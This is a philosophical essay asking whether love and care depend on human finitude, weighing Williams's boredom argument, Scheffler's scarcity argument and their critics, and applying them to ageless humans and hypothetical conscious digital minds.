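# Finitude, vulnerability and mortality as conditions for love and care

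## What it would mean for love to need finitude

Finitude is the condition of being limited in time, strength and ability. Human beings age and die, need one another from birth, and can lose the people they love. Some philosophers hold that love depends on one or more of these limits, so that a being without them could not love, or would love less. An early version of this idea appears in Plato's *Symposium*, where Diotima teaches that people love because they are mortal and want to last. Among modern philosophers, Bernard Williams argued that an endless life would become tedious, Samuel Scheffler argued that people value things as they do because their time is short, and Martin Hägglund argued that people can care only for what they can lose. Critics reply that love requires none of these limits, or that it requires something weaker than death.

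The question has a practical side because minds with fewer of these limits may one day exist. Digital minds, which would run on computers, are one example, and we assume here for the sake of argument that they would be conscious. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) point out that digital minds need not age and that software is easy to reproduce exactly. They break friendship down into loyalty, mutual understanding and a history of interaction, and suggest that digital minds could perhaps sustain more and deeper friendships than humans can, and for far longer.

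In *The Metaphysics We Train*, Shakeri (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion from a reading of Martin Heidegger, the German philosopher who made awareness of death central to human existence. Shakeri argues that an AI model has no death, so nothing is urgent for it and it has no care: "Unless a model can rot, it cannot care." Shakeri is discussing today's machine learning, while Shulman and Bostrom are discussing hypothetical conscious minds. But the premise about death, if true, would apply to any mind that cannot die.

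If love and friendship are part of what makes a future good, then whether love needs finitude matters a great deal. A future of mostly digital minds could hold more love than the human past, or much less, and that affects whether it would be a loss for such minds to replace humanity.

Digital minds could still die. Shulman and Bostrom describe an economy in which owners routinely erase "obsolete" minds and run newer ones on the same hardware. The erased minds would be psychologically adult but would have existed only briefly, even though they could have lived long lives. A digital mind's limits depend on how people build and run it.

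### Love, care and relational goods

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on love describes love between persons as, roughly, caring about someone as the person she is and for her own sake. This covers friends and children as well as romantic partners. It doesn't mention death or loss, so it is a fair starting point. Other accounts, such as David Velleman's, are less neutral. *Personal Relationship Goods* (2018), also in the Stanford Encyclopedia, summarises his view as holding that love for particular people rests on special attention to individuals to whom one is willing to become vulnerable. Adopting that account largely settles in advance that an invulnerable being cannot love.

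In *Love and Death*, Werner objects to a similar defense of Phaedrus, another speaker in the *Symposium*, who holds that lovers are willing to die for one another. A defender can always reply that people unwilling to do so are not really lovers, but this only stipulates a meaning for "love" without proving anything about lovers.

In feminist ethics, "care" can mean the work of meeting someone's needs, such as nursing a baby; a close relationship in which people are committed to each other's wellbeing; or a readiness to notice needs and help. Rousse (2026), in *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI*, uses the word more widely, for the capacity through which persons, projects and relationships matter to someone at all. Caring in this wide sense is morally neutral (a drug cartel cares about its operation), and caregiving is only one expression of it. A being whose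 loved ones never need feeding or nursing has less caregiving to do. Shakeri's argument would have to show that nobody matters to such a being, and this does not follow from its having less caregiving to do.

A relational good is something valuable that exists only between people, such as love, friendship or mutual care. No amount of solitary pleasure can supply it. A robot with no inner life could feed and wash a sick person, but companionship requires access to another mind. So a future full of contented minds could still be short of relational goods.

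### Limits that come together in human life

Because human beings have all their limits at once, it is easy to attribute an effect of one limit to another. *Situating Vulnerability* (2026), a paper on the ethics of humanlike AI, lists mortality alongside bodily need, illness and injury, emotional openness and dependence on care as forms of "inherent" vulnerability. Some of these can exist without the others. Vulnerability means being open to harm or loss, whether or not that includes death, so a person who could never die might still suffer pain or a friend's betrayal.

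The certainty that we will die is separate from the danger that we could die today. Ferrero (2015), in *Agency, Scarcity, and Mortality*, defines mortality as necessary temporal finitude, meaning that a life has an inevitable upper bound. Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025), in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, use the word more loosely. They call an agent "mortal" if it faces end states from which no outside reset can rescue it, even if it might avoid those states for ever. The claim that love needs the danger of death is therefore weaker, and easier to defend, than the claim that love needs death to be certain.

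Ageing is a separate condition that brings decline and gives a life its familiar stages, but Ferrero finds it easy to imagine a life that stays at the mature stage. Dependence, which means needing others to live or to live well, does not require ageing. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) allows that AI systems could be said to need electricity and maintenance, although it stipulates that they have no needs tied to their own welfare. A conscious digital mind would presumably have both kinds of need.

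Two further limits concern choice. Temporal scarcity is having too little time for everything one has reason to do. Ferrero contrasts it with scarcity of opportunities, where taking one path permanently closes others, and argues that an endless life could still involve the latter. A father who misses his daughter's childhood cannot get it back, however long he lives. Christov-Moore and colleagues give a physical version of the point. Unscrewing a glass jar's lid is easy to reverse, but smashing the jar is not, and some paths lead an agent into situations it cannot leave even with infinite time.

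Finally, each human being exists only once. But someone could use a digital mind's stored state to start a second one, and Shulman and Bostrom leave open whether the second would be a new person or another instance of the first.

It also matters whose limits are in question. A lover with scarce time has to choose whom to spend it with, but the danger of loss depends mostly on the beloved. In the *Iliad*, the sea goddess Thetis cannot die, but her son Achilles can, and she grieves for him while he is still alive. If that story makes sense, an immortal lover can fear loss. Conversely, a mortal woman married to a well-protected digital mind has little time but also little reason to fear being widowed. Even two immortal beings could lose each other, since one of them might leave or change beyond recognition.

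### Three claims of different strength

The boldest claim is that love is impossible without finitude. A more moderate one is that love without finitude would be possible but shallower. The most modest is a prediction that people as they are would love less if the limits went away.

One coherent description of an immortal being who loves is enough to refute the claim that love is impossible without death, and Werner offers one. An immortal person with a body would still feel loneliness and lust, want somebody to know and prize them, and wish to reach beyond themselves. Anyone defending the claim would have to show that these feelings and wishes depend on death, and it is hard to see how loneliness does. Werner thinks embodiment explains love better than mortality does. He doubts that disembodied souls could love, because he cannot see how they would meet, communicate or share experiences.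 A digital mind with a robot body could do all three, and perhaps so could one with only a network connection, so his argument gives little reason to doubt that digital minds could love.

Werner is more sympathetic to the claim about depth. He suggests that Diotima's idea better explains why people love "as deeply as we do" than why they love at all. Knowing that time together will run out adds urgency to a relationship and makes it harder to take the other person for granted. He also cites the philosopher James Lenman's idea that much of the meaning of human relationships comes from going through life's stages together, including old age and death. Both sides could be right, each about a different kind of depth. Finite lovers have an obvious advantage if depth means intensity under pressure of time. But if it means knowing another person thoroughly, which is closer to what Shulman and Bostrom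 have in mind, three thousand years of friendship should allow more of it than thirty.

Werner thinks that immortals might take their relationships far less seriously, because they would have endless chances to put things right and no risk of losing anyone to death. That may be true of people, but it is a question for psychology. A finding about people would not transfer directly to digital minds, whose makers might have given them other motives.

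These claims are separate from claims about where care comes from. Christov-Moore and colleagues argue that a vulnerable agent living among others has reason to protect the others' ability to act, because its own future options depend on them, and that regard for others can grow out of this. Even if they are right about the origin, a mind could keep caring after the original conditions had gone, as grown children stay attached to parents they no longer need.

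### Five test cases

In a 2015 essay for the IEET, a technology-ethics institute, the philosopher John Danaher sorts human lives into four kinds: the ordinary life; the deathless life, which cannot end even if the person wants it to; the ageless life, which has no ageing but can still end through accident or violence; and the life that ends only by choice. He notes that Scheffler's argument is strictly about the deathless life, which few advocates of life extension are asking for, though some of the reasoning may carry over to the others.

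Digital minds add two more possibilities, restoration from a backup and copying. In *Backup and Death for Humanlike AI*, Schwitzgebel (2026) imagines Shriya, a conscious AI person who pays for a yearly backup, a stored state from which others can restart her if she is destroyed. She dies in a parachuting accident. A week later a new Shriya arrives, restored from a five-month-old backup, with no memory of the months since. If the last backup had dated from when she was five years old, the accident would have been much more like an ordinary death, and Schwitzgebel suggests that death may be a matter of degree in such cases. A copy is a second mind that is started from the same stored state, runs alongside the first, and lives its own life.

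| Limit | Ordinary human | Ageless life | Deathless life | Digital mind with backups | Digital mind running as several copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain death | Yes | In the long run, at no set age | No | Depends on long-run risk to mind and backups | Depends on long-run risk to each copy |
| Possible death | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, if the backups go too; otherwise loss of recent life | Yes for each copy, while others may carry on |
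| Ageing | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Dependence | Yes | Yes | Not for survival; perhaps for living well | Yes: power, upkeep, safe storage | Yes: power and upkeep |
| Limited time | Yes | Much less | No overall limit | Much less | Less, since copies can work in parallel |
| Irreversible choices | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes; restoring the mind does not restore the world | Yes for each copy, though copies can take different paths |
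| Existing only once | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if only one runs at a time | No |

The deathless life in the table is free of ageing by assumption. In Greek myth Tithonus received endless life without endless youth, and withered.

### Ageless is not deathless

Ending ageing would not end death, though discussions of immortality often confuse the two. At 2024 death rates, 98,541 of every 100,000 Americans born would reach the age of 25 and 98,027 would reach 30 (Arias, Xu and Tejada-Vera, 2026, *United States Life Tables, 2024*). That is 514 deaths in five years, or about 1 in 1,000 people each year, at an age when few people die of ageing.

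If medicine kept everyone's yearly risk of death at 1 in 1,000 forever, people would live another 1,000 years on average. With a constant yearly risk p, the chance of surviving n more years is (1 − p)^n, and the average wait until death is 1/p. By contrast, an actual 25-year-old in the same tables has 55 years left on average. João Pedro de Magalhães, a biologist of ageing, gave a similar figure in Scientific American's *How Old Can Humans Get?*, where he calculated that the average human life span would exceed 1,000 years without ageing.

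Lifespans would vary widely around the average. About 90% of these ageless people would live another century, half would die within 693 years, and 37% would still be alive after 1,000. Roughly 1 in 22,000 would live another 10,000 years.

If two ageless partners face independent risks of death, one of them will die after about 500 years on average. The survivor, whose own risk has not changed, would then live another 1,000 years on average. Someone with ten close friends and relatives would lose the first of them after about a century. Ageless people would be bereaved less often than we are, but they would live with each loss for far longer.

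If the yearly risk of dying stays constant, death is certain in the long run, even with no maximum age. That changes only if the risk keeps falling fast enough. If it started at 1 in 1,000 and halved every year, the chance of ever dying would be about 0.2%. A digital mind that kept storing backups in more and safer places might come close to this, as long as no single disaster or decision could destroy them all.

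## Whether love would go stale in an endless life

An ageless couple who married at 30 could still be married at 900. Williams gave the best-known reason to doubt that they would want to be. In "The Makropulos Case" (1973), he argued that anyone with a human character who lived long enough would run out of things to care about, become incurably bored and lose every reason to go on. This differs from the worry about temporal scarcity, that people with endless time would put everything off.

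### Categorical desires and Elina Makropulos

Most people want food, shelter and healthy teeth on the assumption that they will be alive to need them. Williams calls such desires conditional. They give nobody a reason to stay alive, since the dead don't need these things. He calls desires that do not assume one will be alive categorical. A father who wants to see his daughter grow up, for example, has a reason to stay alive until she has. To show that categorical desires exist, Williams imagines a man who considers suicide and decides against it. The desire that led him to live cannot have depended on his staying alive, because he was deciding whether to do so. Gorman, in *Williams and the Desirability of Body-Bound Immortality Revisited*, adds that for Williams a network of projects normally keeps a person going, and only the loss of most of them would take the meaning out of life.

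Williams took his example from a play by Karel Čapek, which Leoš Janáček turned into an opera. Elina Makropulos's father, a sixteenth-century court physician, tests an elixir on her that stops ageing for 300 years. When the play takes place, she is a celebrated singer who has lived under a series of names with the initials E.M. Williams gives her age as 342, with the body of a woman of 42. In the play she is 337 and looks to be in her thirties, as Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin (2014) note in *Immortality and Boredom*, but the difference does not affect the argument. She has become indifferent to everything, and singing and silence are the same to her. She refuses a second dose and dies, and a young woman destroys the formula.

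Williams thinks that something like this would happen to anyone. For survival to be worth wanting, he thinks, the survivor has to be me, and the life ahead has to hold out some hope for the aims that make me want to survive now. If Elina's character stays fixed, as it does in the story, the same kinds of things keep happening to her until everything that could make sense to a woman like her has already happened. If the events are more varied and her character still does not change, they cannot be affecting her. If each century does change her and give her new desires, she may escape boredom. But the woman who enjoys the year 2500 has none of the aims for which Elina drank the elixir in 1600, so Elina had no reason then to want that future.

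Pereira and Timmerman (2020), in *The (un)desirability of immortality*, break the argument into three steps. First, given enough time, people either satisfy each categorical desire or lose interest in it. Second, they then either become intolerably bored or develop different desires. Third, neither prospect gives them a reason now to want to live that long. Critics have disputed all three steps.

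Williams's conclusion covers very long lives as well as endless ones, since Elina's life went stale within three centuries. She could also have died in that time. As the philosopher John Martin Fischer points out, nothing in the play or the opera suggests that the elixir made her invulnerable. If those who drank it had a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying each year, about a quarter would have died before it wore off. So if Williams is right, the problem applies as much to people who don't age but can still die as to people who can't die.

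### Elina's love affairs

In the play, an old man recognises Elina as a singer he loved fifty years earlier. A young man kills himself for love of her, and she is unmoved. Williams thinks that over three centuries the repeated patterns of her relationships must come to seem inescapable. This is plausible because a woman of 42 can blame bad luck when her third affair ends like the first two, but after the thirtieth she would know which men attract her, what they will quarrel about and roughly when she will leave.

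She also has to change her name and move on before people notice that she does not age, so her lovers cannot know who she is. Williams accepts that this isolation would end if everyone took the elixir, but he thinks it is an empty hope that the boredom would end too. He doubts that much could happen in a world of such people, whom he compares to the Bourbons, the French royal family said to have learned nothing and forgotten nothing.

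This conclusion is premature, because boredom is only one possible cause of Elina's coldness. She has lied to everyone close to her for three hundred years, and she has outlived or abandoned every lover and child she has had. Either would be enough to make a person hold back from the next attachment, and both result from her being the only person who lives this long. A woman whose husband and neighbours were also 300 years old could tell them the truth and would seldom have to bury them. We cannot tell from the story whether Elina would have turned cold among such people. The comparison with the Bourbons does not settle the question, because it assumes that everyone's character is already fixed, and the dispute is about whether people who live together for centuries would go on changing one another.

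### Whether everyone would get bored

Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin think that Williams and his defenders imagine life's pursuits as books in a large library, which a reader with endless time must eventually finish. But people keep writing books, and new diseases keep appearing for doctors to cure. Fischer also separates "self-exhausting" pleasures, such as climbing Everest, which most people would want to do once, from "repeatable" ones, such as hearing a favourite song. A listener will tire of a song that plays on a loop, but not if enough time passes between hearings. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin quote the philosopher Corliss Lamont, who said he still loved water after drinking it for sixty-two years.

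They extend the point to friendship and love. They say it would be bizarre to announce that one has had many friends and has now got everything there is to get out of friendship. This may be less bizarre than they think, since people say much the same about marriage after several divorces, and Elina could say it about lovers. Their better point is that friendship does not consist in collecting insights, so one cannot exhaust a friend as one can a textbook. But one could still grow tired of people in other ways.

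Shelly Kagan, who also doubts that immortality would be good, imagines that after a million years in the galaxy's art museums there would still be pictures one had not seen, but none that could engage one anew. Pereira and Timmerman generalize this into the principle that, for every desire, there is some number of satisfactions after which one more adds nothing. They doubt the principle because nobody has explained what would determine that number, and because close relationships look like an exception, since a tenth close friend does not obviously add less to a life than a ninth.

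Gorman gives the best account of what Kagan may have in mind. According to Gorman, people get bored with something when they run short of ways to engage with it, and a thing can be pleasant and still boring. After watching a favourite film five times in a row, most viewers cannot face a sixth, but the feeling passes in a few months. After a hundred viewings, they may have noticed and thought everything about it that they ever will, and Gorman calls this boredom insurmountable. Williams's argument requires insurmountable boredom with everything at once, in which a person would correctly perceive that nothing is left to take an interest in.

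Gorman thinks that whether love would go stale in an endless life depends on the person. The world may contain endless pursuits, but nobody can take a real interest in all of them, and the number that any one person can care about may be finite. Choosing a hobby because one needs a reason to live rarely works. In a later chapter, *Taking Stock of the Risks of Life Without Death*, Gorman gives the example of wanting to love opera in order to share a grandmother's passion, but never coming to love it. Some pursuits might still last for ever. A painter who succeeds in painting her best picture yet can always try to paint a better one, and a person who wants to do one good deed a day will not run out of people to help.

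Bortolotti and Nagasawa (2009), in *Immortality without boredom*, also conclude that Williams has not shown that an endless life must become boring. They distinguish situational boredom, such as boredom in a long meeting, which ends when the meeting does, from habitual boredom, a settled condition in which nothing appeals. Repetition often makes people bored with a particular thing, but Elina is bored by everything, and Williams needs a reason to think that three centuries of repetition would cause that.

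The necessity claim therefore looks too strong. Gorman warns that nobody can find out whether they are one of the lucky people without living for thousands of years. If an endless life could turn out infinitely good or infinitely bad, ordinary expected-value calculations don't work, and Gorman advises caution. Pereira and Timmerman answer that turning down the elixir is just as risky, since it may mean missing an infinite good. Gorman's warning is strongest against a deathless life, which nobody can end. Elina's elixir had to be renewed, and she stopped taking it when she had had enough.

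Defenders of immortality offer kissing one's spouse as an example of a pleasure that never runs out. Gorman doubts that such pleasures could give anyone a reason to live for billions of years, because boredom can spoil them. Both sides treat the kiss like the glass of water. But people care a good deal about whom they kiss, so how long the kiss stays welcome depends on how they feel about that person, and that question needs separate treatment.

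### Forgetting

An immortal with a human memory could also escape boredom because she would forget most of her life. Christopher Belshaw observes that seeing *Hamlet* for the twentieth time is boring only for someone who remembers the other nineteen. After a thousand years without playing the piano, one could learn it again with fresh enthusiasm.

Gorman replies that memory is selective. People remember their graduation and forget the following week, so the things that interested them most might be the last to fade. Even successful forgetting could make life seem futile. Gorman imagines a therapist who offers a patient tired of life a pill that erases part of his memory, so that he can enjoy his old pleasures again. Some people would gladly take it, while others would find the idea horrible. Pereira and Timmerman report that Roy Perrett finds the prospect of an endless life of forgetting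 and repeating "nauseating".

Forgetting in order to start afresh does more harm in love than in learning the piano, because it also affects another person. A wife whose husband has forgotten their first two centuries together has lost something, even if he finds her stories fascinating. If a friendship consists partly of a history of interaction, as Shulman and Bostrom suggest, then forgetting renews interest by destroying part of the friendship. Couples would do better to forget as people do now, losing the details of most evenings but keeping a sense of what they have been through.

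### Whether a changed person still gets what she wanted

The replies so far concern a person who stays much the same. In the other half of Williams's dilemma, someone who changes enough to stay interested no longer gets what she hoped for. Jeff McMahan's case of the Cure gives this some support. A twenty-year-old man has an illness that will kill him within five years. A treatment would give him about sixty more happy years but transform his personality. He would hate the sports he now enjoys, love music he now despises, drift away from his friends and take up projects that now strike him as absurd. Pereira and Timmerman expect most people to hesitate over the treatment or refuse it.

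The treatment changes a person suddenly, though, while a long life would do so gradually. Sophie-Grace Chappell compares a person's projects to the threads in a rope. Each is short, but they overlap, so a woman at 30 can be connected to herself at 1,000 even if the two share no aims. Marya Schechtman objects that people can also lose their identity slowly, and few would be consoled to learn that they will become political fanatics gradually.

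David Benatar's objection is harder to answer. No infant has any of the desires it will have at 40. If a future with entirely different desires gave a person no reason to live, babies would have no reason to grow up. A defender of Williams could reply that infancy is a special case, because infants have hardly any character to lose. But the same is true, to a lesser extent, of a ten-year-old boy who wants to play professional football and becomes a philosopher, and it would be odd to say that he had no stake in living to 40. Whether a person has a reason to live on seems to depend on the kind of change and on whether they could come to see the point of each stage, not on how different the last stage is from the first.

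### Whether one can run out of a person

Philosophers writing about Williams often list love among the projects that give people reason to go on living. Mitchell-Yellin, in *Reflections on Meaning and Immortality*, gives the traditional examples as being a loving partner, fighting for justice and finishing one's book. The desire to finish a book ends when the book is finished. Love includes some desires of this sort, such as bringing up the children or seeing Venice together. But a husband never finishes being with his wife, and his desire for her life to go well cannot be fully satisfied while she is alive. Williams's argument requires desires to end in one of two ways, and the first, satisfaction, does not apply to the central desires of love.

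He could still lose interest in her. Gorman's account of boredom gives the example of a musician who has mastered every instrument. She can invent more, but slightly longer trumpets will not hold her attention for ever, because new instruments have to differ in ways that interest her. A spouse's new anecdotes won't hold his attention for ever either, but he might stay interested if she learns physics, loses her religion or becomes brave after a timid youth. Gorman thinks that a desire may never run out if what it takes to satisfy it keeps shifting as the world and other people change. The example is the desire to do a good deed every day, and love for someone who keeps changing is similar. It even has an advantage over the painter's endless pictures, because the other person supplies some of the novelty. Unlike repeated viewings of a film, which leave the film the same, a couple's conversations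 can also change them both.

A mind of fixed size has a finite number of possible states, so over endless time it must repeat itself. But a lover whose memory is also of fixed size will have forgotten almost all the earlier occasions. If both minds can grow without limit, neither has to repeat itself. Love is in danger of going stale when the lover keeps growing and the beloved does not, which could easily happen between two digital minds if only one of them received more memory.

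However, people usually get bored before anything repeats completely. They tire of each other mostly because they can predict each other, and a compact memory is enough for that. A wife can know what her husband will say at dinner without remembering ten thousand earlier dinners. So an endless love would stay interesting if each partner kept changing in ways the other could not foresee. Some people still change like this at 80 and some have stopped by 35, which supports Gorman's view that the outcome depends on the person, or in this case on both partners.

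Williams's dilemma also applies to love. If the beloved stays the same, the lover has only repetition, but if he changes without end, he may no longer be the person she fell in love with. Parental love is the clearest counterexample to the second worry. A mother loves a newborn whose character she barely knows, and forty years later she loves a man who shares almost no traits with that baby. Her original hope was for him, whatever he turned out to be like. People fall in love partly with particular qualities, but over time romantic love can come to resemble a parent's love in this respect.

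Love will not survive every change in the beloved. If a gentle man slowly became cruel, his wife could reasonably say that he was no longer the man she had married. Mitchell-Yellin cites studies suggesting that people judge whether someone is still the same person more by moral traits than by any other psychological or bodily feature. The studies did not measure love, but they suggest a way out of the dilemma. A husband who stayed kind and honest while his work, tastes and opinions changed every century could remain recognisably himself and still be hard to predict.

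Boredom with a person need not end love for her. Parents are often bored by their toddlers and still love them. Thaddeus Metz similarly argues that Mother Teresa's life would have been meaningful because of the people she helped, even if every minute of her work with the sick had bored her. If love is caring about someone for her own sake, a man can find his wife's conversation dull and go on loving her, though he would enjoy her company much less. Elina's condition is worse than his, because she no longer cares what happens to anyone. Williams needs an argument that a long life would lead from boredom to indifference, and Elina's case alone does not provide one.

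Mitchell-Yellin proposes that people's reasons to go on living come from what they value, not what they desire, and that the greatest threat to an immortal is that the things she values will disappear. On this view, immortal lovers should worry more about losing each other than about growing tired of each other.

### The odds of staying together

Suppose a couple has a constant 1% chance each year of parting, whether through death, divorce or anything else. The probability that they are still together after n years is 0.99^n, which is 60% after 50 years, 37% after a century, and about 0.004%, or 1 in 23,000, after 1,000 years. Such relationships would last 100 years on average.

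If both partners are ageless and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying in any year, death accounts for only about a fifth of the yearly risk that their marriage will end. About four couples in five would therefore split up before either partner died. The traditional vow to stay together until death would become far harder to keep, even if spouses were as faithful each year as they are now.

A couple can have some chance of staying together forever only if their yearly risk of parting falls fast enough. Let p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on be the risk in each year, given that they have stayed together until then. The chance that they never part is the product (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)… Because 1 − p is never larger than e^(−p), this product is at most e^(−S), where S is the sum of all the yearly risks. The chance is therefore zero if S is infinite. It is greater than zero if S is finite and parting is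 not certain in any year.

| Yearly risk of parting | Together after 50 years | After 1,000 years | For ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% every year | 60% | 0.004% | 0 |
| 1% divided by the number of the year (1%, 0.5%, 0.33%…) | 96% | 93% | 0 |
| 1% at first, then 5% lower each year than the year before | 83% | 82% | 82% |

The middle row is the surprising one. Its risks shrink towards zero, but their sum has no limit, so every such couple is certain to part eventually. Yet more than half would still be together after 10^29 years, vastly longer than the age of the universe. That would satisfy almost anyone who wanted a lasting love, and it is not obvious that lovers who could have it would also have reason to want their love to last for ever.

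We don't know whether a real couple's risk would fall like this. Long practice at living together might lower it, but if boredom builds up as Williams expects, the risk would rise. Low divorce rates among long-married couples would not settle the question, because couples at higher risk tend to divorce early. The rate among the remaining couples would therefore fall even if no couple's own risk changed.

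The arithmetic concerns whether relationships last for ever, not how deep they are. Two people who separate after 300 years may have known each other better than any couple alive today, and two others might stay together for ever out of habit. At a constant 1% yearly risk of separation, someone who lived for 1,000 years and always found a new partner quickly would have about ten relationships, averaging a century each. Their average length would exceed that of nearly every marriage in history, though the succession of partners may sound like Elina's life.

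David Beglin, whose argument Pereira and Timmerman discuss, worries that having so many commitments over an endless life would make each less important. This is plausible for hobbies but less so for people. Parents of five do not seem to love each child a fifth as much as they would love an only child, and widows who remarry can love the second husband as deeply as the first. Ten loves in succession would mainly change what a lover could honestly promise. She could not guarantee that she would stay with someone for the next thousand years, but she could promise to try, as couples who know the divorce rate already do when they marry.

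## Limited time and the choice of whom to love

Samuel Scheffler argues in *Fear, Death, and Confidence*, the third lecture in his book *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), that living for ever would undermine love, along with nearly everything else people value. A woman who loves two men and can marry only one has to give the other up. If she lived for ever, she could marry the first for a few centuries and then the second. Scheffler accepts that it is reasonable to fear death, but he thinks people could not stay confident that their activities were worthwhile if they were never going to die.

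Williams's complaint applies to any life that is long enough, whereas Scheffler's is about a life that never ends. An immortal might never be bored and still, on Scheffler's view, have no clear sense of what was worth caring about.

### Scheffler's three grounds

Scheffler begins with the stages of life. People pass through childhood, adulthood and old age, and judge what they do by the stage they have reached. Learning to read is an achievement at 5 but not at 40. Love also changes with age, and a first romance at 17 differs from a marriage at 80. Scheffler compares a life without a beginning, a middle and an end to a circle without a circumference.

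He also thinks that our ideas of loss, illness, injury, risk and danger get much of their content from our knowledge that we could die at any moment and will die eventually. He doubts that we would understand health, safety or benefit without them. For example, a wife who worries when her husband is late home on an icy night is worrying mainly that he might be dead.

Finally, Scheffler argues that choices matter because time is short. People cannot fit everything in, so they have to decide what is worth doing and whom to spend their lives with. In an interview with Richard Marshall, he says that much of the pressure to form values at all comes from knowing how little time we have. His list of things that we value because of their place in lives that end begins with "love and labor, intimacy and achievement."

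The argument concerns only a life without death, and Scheffler claims no more than that it is "at best unclear" how far immortals would be guided by values.

Oskam and Buben (2026), in *Bergson, Heidegger, and the Temporality of Immortality*, object that Scheffler assumes what he needs to prove. If a human decision is by definition one that a mortal makes, then of course immortals make no human decisions. This is a fair objection to the argument from definition, but Scheffler also claims, without relying on definitions, that people without a time limit would have little need to set priorities.

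### Time as a gift

Suppose a man of 70 has 15 years to live and one free evening a week, which gives him 780 evenings. If he spends 200 of them with a lonely neighbour, his grandchildren get at most 580. The neighbour knows this, and it is part of what his visits mean to her. An immortal with one free evening a week could give her 200 evenings and still have as many left for his grandchildren as they liked.

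The philosopher Richard Wollheim thought that immortality would change choices in this way. Greene (2017), in *Value in Very Long Lives*, quotes his suggestion that instead of asking whether to do one thing or another, we would ask which to do first. "Weather reports would gain an immense importance in our lives," Wollheim wrote. The woman with two suitors would be deciding whom to marry first, though the second man might still be disappointed.

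One way that giving up a scarce evening for someone could matter to love is as evidence of how much the giver cares. A poor friend who lends you her last hundred dollars gives stronger evidence that she cares than a millionaire who lends you the same amount. But the loan helps you just as much either way, and the millionaire may care about you just as much. If the sacrifice matters only as evidence, then immortals would find it harder to tell who loved them, but they wouldn't be loved any less.

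Scheffler needs the stronger claim that setting priorities is part of what caring is. His account of valuing gives this some support. He told Marshall that valuing something means believing it is valuable, being open to various emotions about it, and being disposed to treat facts about it as reasons for action. Someone who never had to put one person ahead of another would rarely have that disposition tested. But a mother with one child never has to choose between her children, and she still treats his needs as reasons for action. Choosing between people tests love and may strengthen it, but love can exist before anyone has to choose.

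An immortal would still have to choose whom to spend each evening with, because immortality would not make the day any longer. Wollheim could reply that the choice involves no loss if everyone else can have a later evening. Greene answers that immortals might prefer good things to come sooner, as most people do. An immortal who gave no weight to anything more than 1,000 years away would make choices much like those of a mortal who expected to live another 1,000 years.

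An immortal without this preference, which some philosophers think is irrational, can end up postponing something good forever. Greene mentions a puzzle from the economist Tjalling Koopmans, the "paradox of the indefinitely postponed splurge". Suppose an immortal is saving for a trip with his friend, and after n years it will be n/(n + 1) as good as a perfect trip. It would be half as good after one year, two-thirds after two, and 90% after nine. Waiting another year always improves the trip, so if he loses nothing by waiting, he never goes.

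He can escape without a bias towards the present. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year that his friend will break with him for good. The expected value of a trip after n years is then n/(n + 1) × 0.98^n, which is highest when n is 7, so he should go after seven years. This works even if both of them are immortal, because his friend has a life of her own and might not wait.

### Scarce time without a finite life

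In *That I Should Die and Others Live* (2013), a commentary in Scheffler's book, Niko Kolodny answers each of the three grounds. An endless life could have stages, because there could be infinitely many of them. Immortals could still face loss, injury and danger, and these might even be worse for them. If people need scarcity in order to value things, a limited lifespan is only one way to get it.

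A person can have limited time for something even in a long or endless life. In ordinary lives, for example, people can have children only during certain years. Richael (2023), in *Immortality and Regret*, takes this example from the philosopher Connie Rosati and extends it to immortals, who could not go back and use a year differently. Scheffler concedes in a note that immortality would not remove every kind of temporal scarcity, but he thinks it would remove the most important kind. Both sides agree that immortals would sometimes be short of time, but they disagree about how much of what we value could depend on those occasions.

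Kolodny also points out that small children care intensely about things, including their parents' attention, although they understand little about death, especially their own. A three-year-old who pushes her baby brother off their mother's lap knows that attention is scarce without knowing that her mother will die.

This is good evidence that love does not have to begin with an awareness of mortality, but weaker evidence about adult love. Scheffler could say that the child wants her mother's attention but does not yet value it in his sense, since she may have no beliefs about what is valuable. He could also say that mortality shapes her life whether or not she knows it. He told Marshall that our values depend both on the fact that we will die and on our knowing it. But if the fact alone were enough, his claim that awareness of our short lives pushes us to form values would add much less to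 his argument.

Greene makes the same point with the reverse case. If what matters is thinking that time is short, then an immortal who wrongly believed she could die would have everything she needed for love. If she loved her husband for 200 years while believing this and then learned the truth, she might become less careful with her evenings, but it would be strange to conclude that she had never loved him or that her love had rested on a mistake.

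Kolodny adds that people can have even an incoherent wish and regret being unable to fulfil it. A couple might also have a more modest wish for one more year together, and want another when that year ends, without ever wishing to live for ever. Scheffler's doubts about whether we can imagine immortality would not apply to these wishes, because each would be for a life much like the one the couple already had.

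### Choices that close other paths

Ferrero develops Kolodny's short reply into a theory. He pictures a life as a route through a garden of forking paths, where each path leads to particular people, experiences and achievements. A choice causes a permanent loss if it puts something out of reach that nothing still within reach could replace. Ferrero defines opportunities as scarce when choices cause such losses, without reference to how long the person lives.

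In a life of abundance, the opposite of scarcity, every option is either interchangeable with the others or sure to come up again, mistakes and delays do no lasting harm, and there is enough time to try everything in any order. Ferrero argues that mortals could live like this. Someone who had only a few things to do, and died after doing each as often as was worthwhile, would have gained nothing from more time. So a finite life does not guarantee scarcity, nor is it required for scarcity, because an immortal could live in a world where new choices kept arising forever and the options not taken never came back.

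The second half of this argument is more convincing than the first, at least for love. Ferrero accepts that if repeating something always adds value, any finite life is too short for it. Another evening with a person one loves is usually worth having, however many there have been. For people who love someone in this way, mortality is enough to make time scarce, and Scheffler is right that it gives importance even to ordinary evenings. Without death, most evenings would lose that importance, except those that could never come again.

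Time would not be scarce for immortals simply because it flows and cannot be reversed, though Oskam and Buben think it would be. If every opportunity came back each spring, last year would still be gone, but nobody would have lost anything by missing that year's opportunities. Their claim that some projects have built-in deadlines is stronger. For example, nobody can become the world's greatest hot-dog eater once people have stopped holding the contests.

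Ferrero also thinks that love, care, friendship and solidarity reach their fullest expression only in response to the losses and suffering that come with scarce opportunities. But he does not think all care depends on scarcity. Pain, disappointment and betrayal can hurt people no matter what happens to them later, and an immortal could understand why a friend in pain wanted company.

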